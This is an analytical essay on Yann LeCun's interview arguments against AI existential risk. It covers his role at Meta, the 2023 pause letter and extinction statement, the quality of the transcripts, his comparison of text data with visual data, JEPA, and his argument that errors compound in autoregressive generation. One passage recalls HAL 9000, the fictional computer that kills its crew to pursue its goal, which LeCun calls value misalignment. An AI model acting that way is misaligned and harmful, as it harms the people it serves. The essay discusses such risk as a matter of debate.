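# Yann LeCun's podcast arguments against AI existential risk, and how far they spoke for Meta

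## LeCun's post at Meta and the interviews he gave

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who worked at Facebook, later Meta, from 2013 to 2025 and has been a professor at New York University since 2003. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and the press often calls the three the "godfathers of AI". In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. LeCun thinks they are wrong, and for several years he was the best-known researcher to say so. He made much of his case on podcasts and in interviews while he held a senior post at Meta, which builds AI. The merit of his arguments is a separate question from whether he was speaking for the company.

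A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. It learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units until its outputs match a set of examples. LeCun's best-known contribution is the convolutional network, which he developed at Bell Labs from 1988, after a year in Toronto under Hinton. A convolutional network passes the same small pattern detectors over every part of an image, so once it has learned to recognise an edge in one corner, it can recognise that edge anywhere. Early versions read handwritten characters, and NCR and other firms used such a system to read bank cheques. Much of the field long dismissed neural networks. In the interview *Yann LeCun* (2023), TIME asked him whether being proved right about them had made him surer of his present opinions, and he replied only that he had always been opinionated.

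Facebook hired LeCun at the end of 2013 to found its fundamental research laboratory, FAIR. He described the job to Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts long interviews, in the January 2022 episode *Yann LeCun* of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Facebook's AI group had about a dozen people when he arrived. He directed the laboratory for three and a half years, hired its first scientists and explained to Facebook's leadership why fundamental research had to be open. He then became chief scientist, thinking about strategy and running his own research group. He told Fridman he was "not doing day to day management" any more; Joelle Pineau and Antoine Bordes ran FAIR by then. He was also a vice president and had what he called a decent view of the company, but he took no part in its decisions on content moderation.

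Journalists tended to make LeCun's post sound bigger than it was. Roose (2023) wrote in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that LeCun "leads Meta's A.I. research efforts", more than a year after LeCun had said that other people ran the laboratory.

### Language models and the dispute of 2023

Specialists had long argued about AI risk, and the debate reached the wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

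LeCun explained how an LLM works in his third conversation with Fridman, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). Training hides some of the words in a passage and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. If the network is given only the words before the gap, it learns to predict what comes next. Rather than a single answer, it produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. In the 2022 interview, his example was a sentence about a cat chasing something in the kitchen, where "mouse" and "lizard" make sense but very few of the other hundred thousand or so entries do. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, and a chatbot produces its whole answer this way. LeCun bases two of his main objections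 on the facts that an LLM learns mostly from text and produces its output one token at a time.

Existential risk, in this dispute, means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This includes a future in which people survive but can no longer correct or switch off the systems that run their affairs. The term doesn't cover biased decisions, false information or lost jobs, however serious, and LeCun has never denied that AI brings problems of this kind.

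Two public documents brought the matter into the news. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Bengio signed the letter, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), and it eventually received more than 31,000 signatures.

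The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence of 22 words put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he had kept it short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign. More than 350 people did, including Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. LeCun did not sign, and a forum post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the document, remarked that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed "but notably not Meta".

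By then the worry had spread well beyond computer science. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that 42% of 119 chief executives polled at a Yale meeting that June thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Because two of the three prizewinners shared the worry, reporters and podcast hosts had an obvious reason to interview the third, LeCun.

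### The interviews, 2019 to 2026

Fridman's three conversations with LeCun are the longest run of interviews by one host. The first, *Yann LeCun*, appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. In 2023 Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, publicly discussed the pause letter with LeCun, in a conversation available as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. The business show 20VC interviewed him in May 2023 for *Yann LeCun on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Dominate Humanity*.

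Later hosts asked more about the limits of LLMs. They include the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast, the hosts of The Information Bottleneck on *EP20* (2025), and Jacob Effron on Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026). *EP20* came out as LeCun was leaving Meta.

| Date | Show and host | His title then | His line on risk, or on how near powerful AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Lex Fridman Podcast 36, Lex Fridman | Vice president and chief AI scientist, Facebook | How to choose goals for autonomous machines is "a little too abstract" a question while none exist |
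| January 2022 | Lex Fridman Podcast 258, Lex Fridman | Chief AI scientist, Meta | AI is "an amplifier for human intelligence" |
| 2023 | *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Andrew Ng | Vice president and chief AI scientist, Meta | AI that wants to dominate humanity is "completely implausible" |
| May 2023 | 20VC, Harry Stebbings | Vice president and chief AI scientist, Meta | It is crazy to assume that AI will want to dominate people (the show's paraphrase) |
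| March 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast 416, Lex Fridman | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Catastrophe scenarios rest on assumptions that are "mostly false" |
| 2025 | Big Technology Podcast, Alex Kantrowitz | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Scaling up LLMs will not produce human-level AI: "Absolutely no way" |
| December 2025 | The Information Bottleneck 20, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush | Leaving Meta for his own company, AMI Labs | The plan to reach superintelligence by training LLMs further is "complete bullshit" |
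| May 2026 | Unsupervised Learning 86, Jacob Effron | Former chief AI scientist, Meta | LLMs are useful but a dead end, because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions |

LeCun also talked to Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, for a podcast that *The Future of AI with Yann LeCun* (Pappas, 2025) introduced. A journal published *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), his conversation with James Manyika, a Google executive who had signed the one-sentence statement.

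The tone of the interviews changed a good deal over these years. Fridman opened the 2019 interview with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew, and wondered whether HAL was flawed or evil. LeCun said it was neither. He called HAL a case of "value misalignment", in which a machine that has a goal but no constraints, such as a rule against killing people, does damaging things to reach that goal. The people he now argues with believe something close to this. He compared the remedy to lawmaking, which people have practised for millennia, and then set the subject aside. He said that nobody knew how to build an autonomous intelligent machine, so asking how to design its objective was "a little too abstract". Two and a half years later, the question Fridman introduced as the hard one was whether Facebook had been bad for society.

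By 2023 LeCun was calling his opponents "AI doomers", a phrase that Ng identified as his. He told Ng that the call for a pause smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", but he distinguished between its signatories. A few feared that someone would switch on a superhuman machine that would soon doom everyone. Others, whom he found "much more reasonable" and agreed with, worried about toxic, false or uncontrollable output. In June LeCun told a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", Taylor reported, and TIME reported that he had likened such fears to an "apocalyptic cult". A chapter of about sixteen minutes in his 2024 conversation with Fridman is headed "AI doomers".

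LeCun's language hardened more than his position did. His 2019 *Scientific American* article with Tony Zador, "Don't Fear the Terminator", argued that machines would have no motive to dominate anyone, and he was still making that point to Ng four years later. His remark to Ng that safety discussions were "premature" without a blueprint for human-level AI restated the 2019 answer. He told both Ng and the Paris audience that there was "no question" machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, and he never said otherwise.

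LeCun's position changed in one respect. In 2019 he thought it was too early to ask how to make such a machine safe, but in 2023 he told TIME that he had thought about the problem for years and believed he knew a way. He also kept saying that it was too early, which doesn't fit well with that claim.

### What the transcripts can bear

Quotations from these conversations mostly come from transcripts, which vary in quality. The 2022 Fridman transcript is unedited machine output with no speaker labels, so a careless reader can attribute Fridman's words to LeCun. One machine transcript of the 2019 episode spells LeCun's name "Jan Lekun", and another Lex Fridman Podcast transcript has "Yanlacun". One transcript of the Big Technology Podcast episode gives the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's name as "Dwarves Patel".

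Errors like these are harmless because anyone can see them, but others change the meaning. The Ng transcript, which an editor reworked heavily for readability, has LeCun saying that "human intelligence is not intelligent", but the next sentences make it nearly certain that he said "not general". The 2024 Fridman transcript carries a warning about errors, even though it was prepared by people rather than software. In the passage on whether a cleverer species always wipes out the others, it has "distinguishing" where LeCun must have meant "extinguishing". The published notes for 20VC phrase his views as questions, such as why he believes "it is nonsense that AI is dangerous", and the wording is the show's.

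Even a perfect transcript would contain imprecise claims, because people speak loosely. LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that he had directed FAIR for three and a half years, which, counting from December 2013, would mean he left the role in mid-2017. A few minutes later he said he had stepped down three and a half years before the interview, which would mean mid-2018. That inconsistency is unimportant, but a more important one came in 2024, when he said that LLMs cannot understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan, "or they can only do them in a very primitive way", and added almost at once that "they certainly can't plan". A system that plans badly is consistent with the first claim but not the second, and in a paper LeCun would have had to choose between them.

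The hosts seldom made LeCun choose. Ng is an old friend who also opposed the pause, and when an audience member brought up Bengio's signature, LeCun attributed it partly to Bengio's political opinions, which differed from his own. Fridman had signed the Statement on AI Risk, and in 2024 he pressed LeCun on machines that could persuade anyone of anything and on the parallel with nuclear weapons. But he let most answers stand, and he urged LeCun never to stop his sardonic posts. None of the conversations in the table is a debate with a prepared critic.

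An advantage of print interviews is that editors can add context to LeCun's claims. When he compared AI safety to the decades of patient engineering that made airliners safe, TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died as a result of the trial and error. Podcast listeners hear the same comparison without that note.

A claim that LeCun made in several places over several years is much better evidence of what he thinks than a striking phrase from a single show. His main arguments meet this standard. The claim that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, for instance, appears in the 2019 article, in the discussion with Ng, in the TIME interview and again with Fridman in 2024, with much the same reasoning each time.

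## The argument that text cannot teach a machine how the world works

LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence one day, but he doesn't think LLMs will do so, so he doesn't see their rapid improvement as a sign that danger is near. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he named four abilities that LLMs lack or have only in primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He considers all four essential to intelligence in people and animals.

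The list has shifted over the years. In 2022 he told Fridman that machine learning faced three challenges, none of them memory: getting machines to represent the world, to reason in a way that suits how neural networks learn, and to learn plans at several levels of detail. When Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic interviewed him on stage in July 2025, he named the same four abilities as in 2024, but his verdict was milder. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that LLMs could not really do these things "to the extent that we'd like".

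He gave Fridman no reason for the claim about memory in that opening answer, but his meaning is clear enough. Training fixes the strengths of an LLM's connections, and in a conversation the program works only from the text it is given. His doubts about reasoning and planning belong mostly to a separate argument about how LLMs produce text. His claim about the physical world is based on what LLMs learn from.

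LeCun often cites Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers but grasping an object is very hard. LLMs can pass the bar exam, LeCun told Fridman, but no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear the table and fill the dishwasher like a 10-year-old who has seen it done once. Human-level AI has to match people across the whole range of mental tasks, so a system with these gaps wouldn't qualify. Even if he is right that text can't teach a machine how the world works, such a system might still be very good at writing software or persuading people, and much of what his opponents fear requires no physical skill. His argument therefore bears more on when human-level AI will arrive than on whether a lesser system could do serious harm.

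### Bytes of text and bytes of sight

LeCun's favourite evidence is a calculation. He told Fridman that an LLM typically trains on about 10^13 tokens, roughly all the publicly available text on the internet. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all, which implies a fast but plausible pace of about 340 tokens a minute.

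He then compared the LLM's text with the visual data a four-year-old has received. Developmental psychologists say that a child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun put the capacity of the optic nerve at roughly 20 megabytes a second. Multiplying the two gives 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, about 58 times as much as the text. (He rounded the child's total to 10^15, which makes the ratio 50.) He concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world, and much less of it from language than we imagine.

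The figure for the optic nerve is the weakest of these inputs. A listener who went through the numbers in a forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, found most of them reasonable but came across an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye. That is about 2 megabytes a second for the pair, a tenth of LeCun's figure. The estimate came from an answer on a question-and-answer website, so it isn't very authoritative either. The same post mentioned a public dataset of 30 trillion tokens, three times the size of LeCun's corpus. Both changes greatly affect the ratio, as the table shows. Every row keeps his 16,000 hours and his two bytes per token.

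| Rate of visual input | Training text | Child's total | Text total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MB per second | 10 trillion tokens | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 58 |
| 20 MB per second | 30 trillion tokens | 1.15 × 10^15 bytes | 6 × 10^13 bytes | 19 |
| 2 MB per second | 10 trillion tokens | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 5.8 |
| 2 MB per second | 30 trillion tokens | 1.15 × 10^14 bytes | 6 × 10^13 bytes | 1.9 |

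LeCun himself seems to have moved down this table. In July 2025 he told Thompson that a four-year-old has taken in "as much information through vision as the biggest LLMs today", which is a ratio of about 1. He gave no byte figures then, but at 2 megabytes a second the two totals would match if the LLM had read about 58 trillion tokens.

Oddly, he drew the same conclusion from the new ratio as from the old one. If a child sees 50 times as much data as an LLM reads, one can argue that the LLM hasn't had enough data. If the amounts are equal, the argument has to rest instead on what the data contain or on how efficiently the child learns from them. There may well be a good argument of that kind. A four-year-old knows a great deal about solid objects, and no one has found a way to get the same knowledge out of an equal number of bytes of prose. But then the byte count is only an illustration,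 and the argument depends on a claim about what text leaves out.

### Compression, redundancy and people born blind

In 2024, Fridman immediately challenged the comparison between text and visual data. He said language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more information than a byte of visual data. Perhaps, he suggested, language contains enough to build a model of the world, including the physical world.

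LeCun first answered that he thinks intelligence needs grounding in some reality, though he acknowledged that philosophers and cognitive scientists are split on the question. He sees language as only an approximate representation of what we perceive and of our mental models. He said people don't use words when they picture a water bottle rotated 90 degrees or plan how to build something out of wood.

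About half an hour later, LeCun gave a better answer on compression. He conceded Fridman's point that language might represent more information per byte, but said this also makes it harder to learn from. LLMs and LeCun's own systems both learn by predicting hidden parts of their data, a method called self-supervised learning. This works only if the data is redundant enough for the visible part to give some clue to the hidden part, and video is far more redundant than text.

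This also addresses a common objection to the byte count, that most visual data are repetitive. The forum post suggests that the real information content of what a child sees is orders of magnitude below the raw figure. LeCun can accept that and reply that the child learns from the repetition. He is partly right, because no part of a perfectly compressed file helps to predict any other, so a self-supervised learner would get nothing from it. But an hour of video of a blank wall is almost entirely redundant, and it teaches almost nothing. The value of data to a learner depends on how much learnable structure they hold, which a byte count doesn't measure. LeCun's answer defends the idea that video is worth learning from, but it means he can no longer rely on the number he began with.

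People blind from birth are a harder case for his argument. They receive none of the 10^15 bytes of visual data, yet they reason as well as anyone and know that a dropped cup falls. LeCun told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision and hearing a little less, so on his figures a blind child still takes in far more through the senses than the LLM takes in as text. That seems a fair defence of grounding in general, since blind children have bodies and handle things. But their case also shows that nothing specific to sight can be essential, and that a child can miss an enormous share of the data with surprisingly little loss of understanding.

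The comparison also leaves out evolution. If babies are born knowing something about objects, their four years of looking are not all their training data. When LeCun said in the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview that even a cat knows basic physics, Fridman pointed out that cats evolved. LeCun replied that cats learn it, as we do. He thinks babies learn even object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, within about three months. As evidence for the power of learning, he cited MIT experiments in which researchers connected baby ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that part came to process vision instead. The experiments show that brain tissue adapts a good deal to its input, but not that object permanence is learned, and LeCun acknowledged that cognitive scientists disagree very widely about whether it is.

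LeCun told both Fridman and Thompson that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that this reality could be simulated rather than physical, as long as it supplies much richer information than text that people have written. So a program that acts in a simulated world and observes the results might meet his requirement without a robot body. This requirement doesn't specify how rich the simulation would have to be.

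### What everyone knows and nobody writes down

Fridman made his better objection an hour into the 2024 conversation. If he knocked over a cup and LeCun made fun of him, he argued, the joke would convey that cups fall, and perhaps that some of them break, without stating it. Given a trillion such jokes, a reader who had never seen a cup could work out the physics, because producing sensible language about cups requires it.

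LeCun disagreed. He said people leave out what they already have in common because they don't need to communicate it. Two speakers understand each other by drawing on years of experience of the same world, while an LLM has only the words. He thinks most of what we learned as babies is not present in text.

I doubt either man could win this argument by intuition alone, since both describe something real. People leave out the obvious, but what they say still bears traces of it. The two men disagree about how much a learner can recover from those traces, which experiments can test. LeCun had supplied a test case two years earlier.

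The test case for this argument is LeCun's most quoted prediction, made about 58 minutes into the 2022 interview. He had just said that nobody could make a machine intelligent from text alone. He gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. It is obvious to you that the object moves too, because it is sitting on the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. However powerful a machine trained on text might be, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", he said "it's never gonna learn about this".

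The prediction as worded has failed, since chatbots now answer the question correctly, as anyone can check by asking one. Its premise was doubtful even when LeCun stated it, because physics textbooks have long set the same problem with a crate on the back of an accelerating truck. The crate keeps up as long as the truck's acceleration stays below the coefficient of friction times the acceleration due to gravity, or about 3 metres per second squared for a coefficient of 0.3. Above that limit the crate gets left behind, so the textbook answer is more exact than the one LeCun called obvious.

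A correct answer to this question proves less than it seems to, though. Transcripts of the interview state that the object moves with the table, so a later model may have learned the answer from them. Many current chatbots have also been trained on images. A better test would change the scene until no published text matched it, and would use a model trained only on text.

LeCun gave the example while dismissing Cyc, a decades-old project to write down common-sense facts by hand in the hope that common sense would emerge. Cyc lacks any fact that nobody wrote down, but an LLM can combine what it has read about trucks, trays and friction to produce a sentence that no one wrote. LeCun's argument treats the two cases alike, which I think is a mistake.

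By 2024 he was claiming less. He allowed that an LLM could probably learn from text that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but said there were probably "more complex scenarios of this type" in which an LLM might not be able to tell what was possible. This position is much easier to defend but also much harder to test, because when an LLM handles a scenario well, a defender can always reply that the scenario wasn't complex enough.

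Fridman said that if he had applied LeCun's reasoning three years earlier, he would never have predicted how good LLMs would become. LeCun replied that their success made sense to him because it showed the power of self-supervised learning, which he had championed for years. He admitted that the gains from making these models very large had surprised him, around the time of GPT-2. He also said that we are "fooled by their fluency" when they seem to understand the world.

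### Why not just add video?

Engineers can try to make up for an LLM's lack of visual experience by giving it images. LeCun told Fridman that they usually train a separate vision system to turn an image into tokens like those an LLM takes as input, then feed the LLM these tokens along with the text. In 2024 he called such extensions "hacks". He said the systems hadn't learned from video and didn't understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment". He expected that combining vision and language would eventually succeed, but thought that doing it too early was a kind of cheating, because language would hide the vision system's weaknesses. He wanted machines to reach the level of a cat first.

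So LeCun's case against current systems also has to explain why the method behind LLMs won't work on video. He argues that an LLM handles uncertainty by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible video frame in the same way. Even for a tiny image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible versions has more than 24,000 digits. Much of what comes next in a video also can't be predicted. If a camera pans across a room, a good model might predict a wall and a light, but not the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet.

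LeCun and his colleagues at FAIR spent about ten years trying to get past this. They gave their networks an extra input, called a latent variable, to represent everything the system couldn't yet see. They tried several families of image-generating network. They also hid parts of images and trained networks to fill them in, hoping the networks would form useful internal descriptions of the images. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that all this had been "a complete failure". His evidence was that the same network recognised objects much better when it learned from labelled images.

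He had been more positive in 2022, when he told Fridman that a new paper from FAIR's group in Menlo Park had made the fill-in method work very well on images. The network he described hides patches of an image and reconstructs them, which matches the masked autoencoder he listed among the failures two years later. Perhaps better methods had lowered his opinion of it. Either way, he was judging the method against what he wanted from it when he called it a "complete failure".

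According to Digital Watch's record of his conversation with Thompson, LeCun agreed that engineers can now train systems to produce "cute looking video", but he said this was far from understanding the physics underneath. The distinction is reasonable, since a generator only has to produce one continuation that looks right, and it can look right even when objects in it behave impossibly. But the argument that nobody can represent all possible futures doesn't by itself show that a system that generates good ones has learned nothing about how objects move.

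### JEPA, his alternative

LeCun proposes that networks predict an abstract description of a scene instead of its pixels, using a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He gives the example of a car driving along a tree-lined road on a windy day. No one can predict how each leaf will move, and the driver doesn't need to know. A good description would record that the leaves are moving but omit the details of their motion, so that the network uses its capacity for what it can predict.

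Training starts with an image, x, and a damaged copy, x′, which might have a large block missing. One encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, produces a representation of the full image, E(x). A second encoder, usually identical or nearly so, does the same for the damaged copy. A third network, the predictor P, predicts the full image's representation from that of the damaged copy. The error is the distance between P(E(x′)) and E(x), and training adjusts the networks to reduce it. The system never has to redraw the missing pixels.

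Such a system can easily reach zero error without learning anything if its encoders produce the same list of numbers for every image. Researchers call this collapse. An LLM doesn't have this problem because its target is a real word that it can't alter, whereas a JEPA helps to produce its own target.

LeCun worked on a first remedy, contrastive learning, at Bell Labs in the early 1990s. NCR wanted to store a description of a customer's signature in the 80 bytes available on a credit card's magnetic strip. His group trained two copies of a network to give similar outputs for two signatures by the same person and different outputs for signatures by different people. The system worked, but NCR never used it. LeCun lost his enthusiasm for contrastive learning because long representations can differ in so many ways that training needs an enormous number of mismatched pairs.

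The newer methods need only matching pairs. One group, including Barlow Twins and VICReg from LeCun's own collaborators, rewards the network for keeping its representations informative, which discourages it from giving every input the same output. In 2022 LeCun said VICReg was what he had been most excited about in machine learning in 15 years. Another group, including DeepMind's BYOL and FAIR's DINO and I-JEPA, trains only the branch that sees the damaged image. The other branch changes because it shares the first one's weights, and what LeCun called "various tricks" keep the two from collapsing to a constant output.

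How the training images are altered also matters. Many earlier systems learned from images that researchers had shifted, rescaled, blurred or recoloured. LeCun explained in 2022 that a network trained to treat a shifted cat as the same cat also learns to discard the cat's position, so its representations are poor at locating things. I-JEPA, the version for images, only hides regions, so researchers don't need to know which distortions are harmless.

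V-JEPA, which was new when LeCun spoke to Fridman in 2024, applies the same idea to video. It hides the same region of every frame in a clip, typically 16 frames long, and predicts the representation of the complete clip. LeCun said that a classifier trained on labelled examples could use these representations to identify the action in a clip "with pretty good accuracy", and that V-JEPA was his team's first system to learn good representations of video. He also reported preliminary signs that it could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, changing shape or jumping to another place.

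The second result bears much more directly on his argument, because people can often recognise an action from its setting, but noticing that an object has vanished when it shouldn't have requires some expectation about objects. That result was also more tentative than the first, and he gave no figures for either. He didn't compare V-JEPA with an LLM that had image input, so the results support the claim that JEPA learns something about physics but don't show that such a model fails to.

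V-JEPA as he described it in 2024 was also not yet a world model in his sense, because it learned from video without being told about actions. He told Fridman that to build a world model, developers would show a system the beginning of a video, tell it what action follows, and train it to predict the representation of what happens next. With video from a car's dashboard, the action might be turning the wheel 10 degrees. A system that can do this can compare possible actions before taking one, which is the basis of his plan for safe AI. Asked whether this approach could lead to a model good enough to drive a car, he said "possibly", and that it would take a while. In July 2025 he told Thompson that his group had released a new example of the architecture a few weeks earlier.

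LeCun still expects language models to be useful. He told Fridman that an LLM could handle the upper levels of a plan, such as booking a flight to Paris, while something like JEPA handled the parts that words can't describe, such as getting out of a chair. He told Thompson that LLMs would still turn a machine's thoughts into language. He said that AI systems will reach human-level intelligence, but that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". His claim about LLMs is therefore partly a matter of naming. Engineers could keep adding vision, memory and a world model to today's systems until they reached human-level intelligence, and he could still say that LLMs had never reached it.

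## The argument that word-by-word prediction cannot reason or plan

LeCun doubts that LLMs can reason or plan because they write one token at a time. He thinks this makes errors build up as an answer gets longer and prevents an LLM from using more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Both claims are partly arithmetic, so they're easier to check than his claims about what text leaves out.

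### How errors build up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites the first argument from slides for a New York University debate in March 2023, one of which LeCun headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He explained a year later on the Lex Fridman Podcast that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is e for every token, whatever came before, an answer of n tokens stays reasonable throughout with probability (1 − e)^n.

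The result falls quickly. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, survives 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens survives about 0.004% of the time. For an even chance at 1,000 tokens, e has to be about 0.07%, or one bad token in 1,440. Even then, an answer of 10,000 tokens would survive only about once in a thousand attempts. (LeCun told Fridman that the probability of nonsense "increases exponentially". Strictly, it's the probability of avoiding nonsense that shrinks exponentially, while the probability of nonsense climbs towards 100% and levels off.)

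LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He didn't mention an equally important assumption, that an answer can never return to the reasonable set after leaving it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument and explicitly states this assumption as the condition that adding tokens to two sequences never brings them closer together. The condition holds if you compare an answer with a perfect one token by token, because a wrong token stays on the page, but not if you only care about the conclusion. For example, "17 × 6 is 112, no, 102" contains a mistake but still gives the right answer.

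The formula goes to zero because it sets the chance of recovering from an error to zero. Suppose instead that each token has a 1% chance of derailing a good answer and a 5% chance of rescuing a derailed one. As answers get longer, the share on track then settles at 0.05 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 83%. These rates are invented, but any constant chance of recovery above zero keeps the share from falling to zero.

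LLMs do recover from some mistakes. The research organisation METR measures what AI agents can do. These are LLMs that work through tasks on their own with tools such as a command line. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read a sample of transcripts from failed runs. They judged that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes than earlier ones, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

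Tokens also differ in how much they matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point to measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. They divide an answer's n tokens into k key ones, with error rate e_key, and the rest, with a much lower rate e_non. The probability that the answer is correct is then (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k). If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and have a 1% error rate, and errors in the others are ignored, that probability is 40%. LeCun's formula, which applies the 1% rate to all 1,000 tokens, gives 0.004%.

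But the curve still has the shape he described. If 9% of the tokens are key when the answer reaches 10,000 tokens, the chance of a correct answer is down to about 0.01%. The decay slows only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer, perhaps because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge they haven't fitted their curves to data. Their measure also doesn't quite capture which tokens are key, since a digit in a sum may depend only on the line above it and still decide the result.

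They also rely on majority voting, in which a program samples several answers to one question and takes the most common. In an experiment they cite, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They argue that uniform errors would rule out such a gain, which seems too strong. If 37% of the answers are right and the wrong ones are scattered, a vote will usually pick the right one even when LeCun's formula holds exactly, so voting works around the formula more than it refutes it.

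Fridman asked LeCun whether there might be a pull back towards the truth, since the training data presumably contain plenty of it. LeCun said no and made a different argument. He said developers can train a system on good answers to perhaps 80% of what people ask, but training covers only a tiny part of all possible prompts. A random string of characters can throw a chatbot off, he said, as can swapping a few words of a question into another language. He called the system "a giant lookup table essentially". When Fridman asked what fraction of the prompts people actually write would break it, LeCun gave no figure but said there was a very long tail.

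This second argument is about novelty, whereas the formula is about length. A question falls in the long tail because it is unusual, whatever its length. So a fair test of LeCun's position needs new problems as well as long ones.

### Longer tasks and the failure rate

Sinha and colleagues rearranged the formula to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. If the agent gets each step right with probability p and can't correct itself, it can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps with success rate s. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

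They then tested the assumptions by giving models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

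Next they edited the record of the conversation and inserted wrong totals at a chosen rate. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and making the models larger didn't fix this. As LeCun had suspected, errors are not independent. Here one error raises the chance of another, which makes the outcome worse than his formula predicts. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to write out reasoning before answering. The accuracy of these versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

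METR's tasks, which are mostly software engineering with some cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, are closer to real work than adding up numbers is. METR records how long skilled people take over each task and estimates the task length at which a given agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that he could fit the results about as well as METR's own curve did by assuming that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time. This rule has the same form as LeCun's formula, which uses tokens instead of minutes.

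Under this rule, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It can manage 99% reliability only on tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life. Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, which is what LeCun would expect. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly. They had about a 50% chance at an hour and a half and were still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant rate would leave them at about 6%.

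However, the half-life was doubling about every seven months from one generation of models to the next. A model's chance of success can therefore fall exponentially as a task gets longer, even while newer models improve exponentially. LeCun's formula is consistent with this because it only describes what happens at a given error rate. To establish a permanent limit, he would need a reason why the error rate can't keep falling. The closest he came to giving Fridman one was the long tail of odd prompts.

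Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him. Hamilton fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is smaller if the rate falls as the task proceeds. He estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A k below 1 makes success on long tasks much more likely. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 succeeds about 20% of the time, compared with 6% if k is 1.

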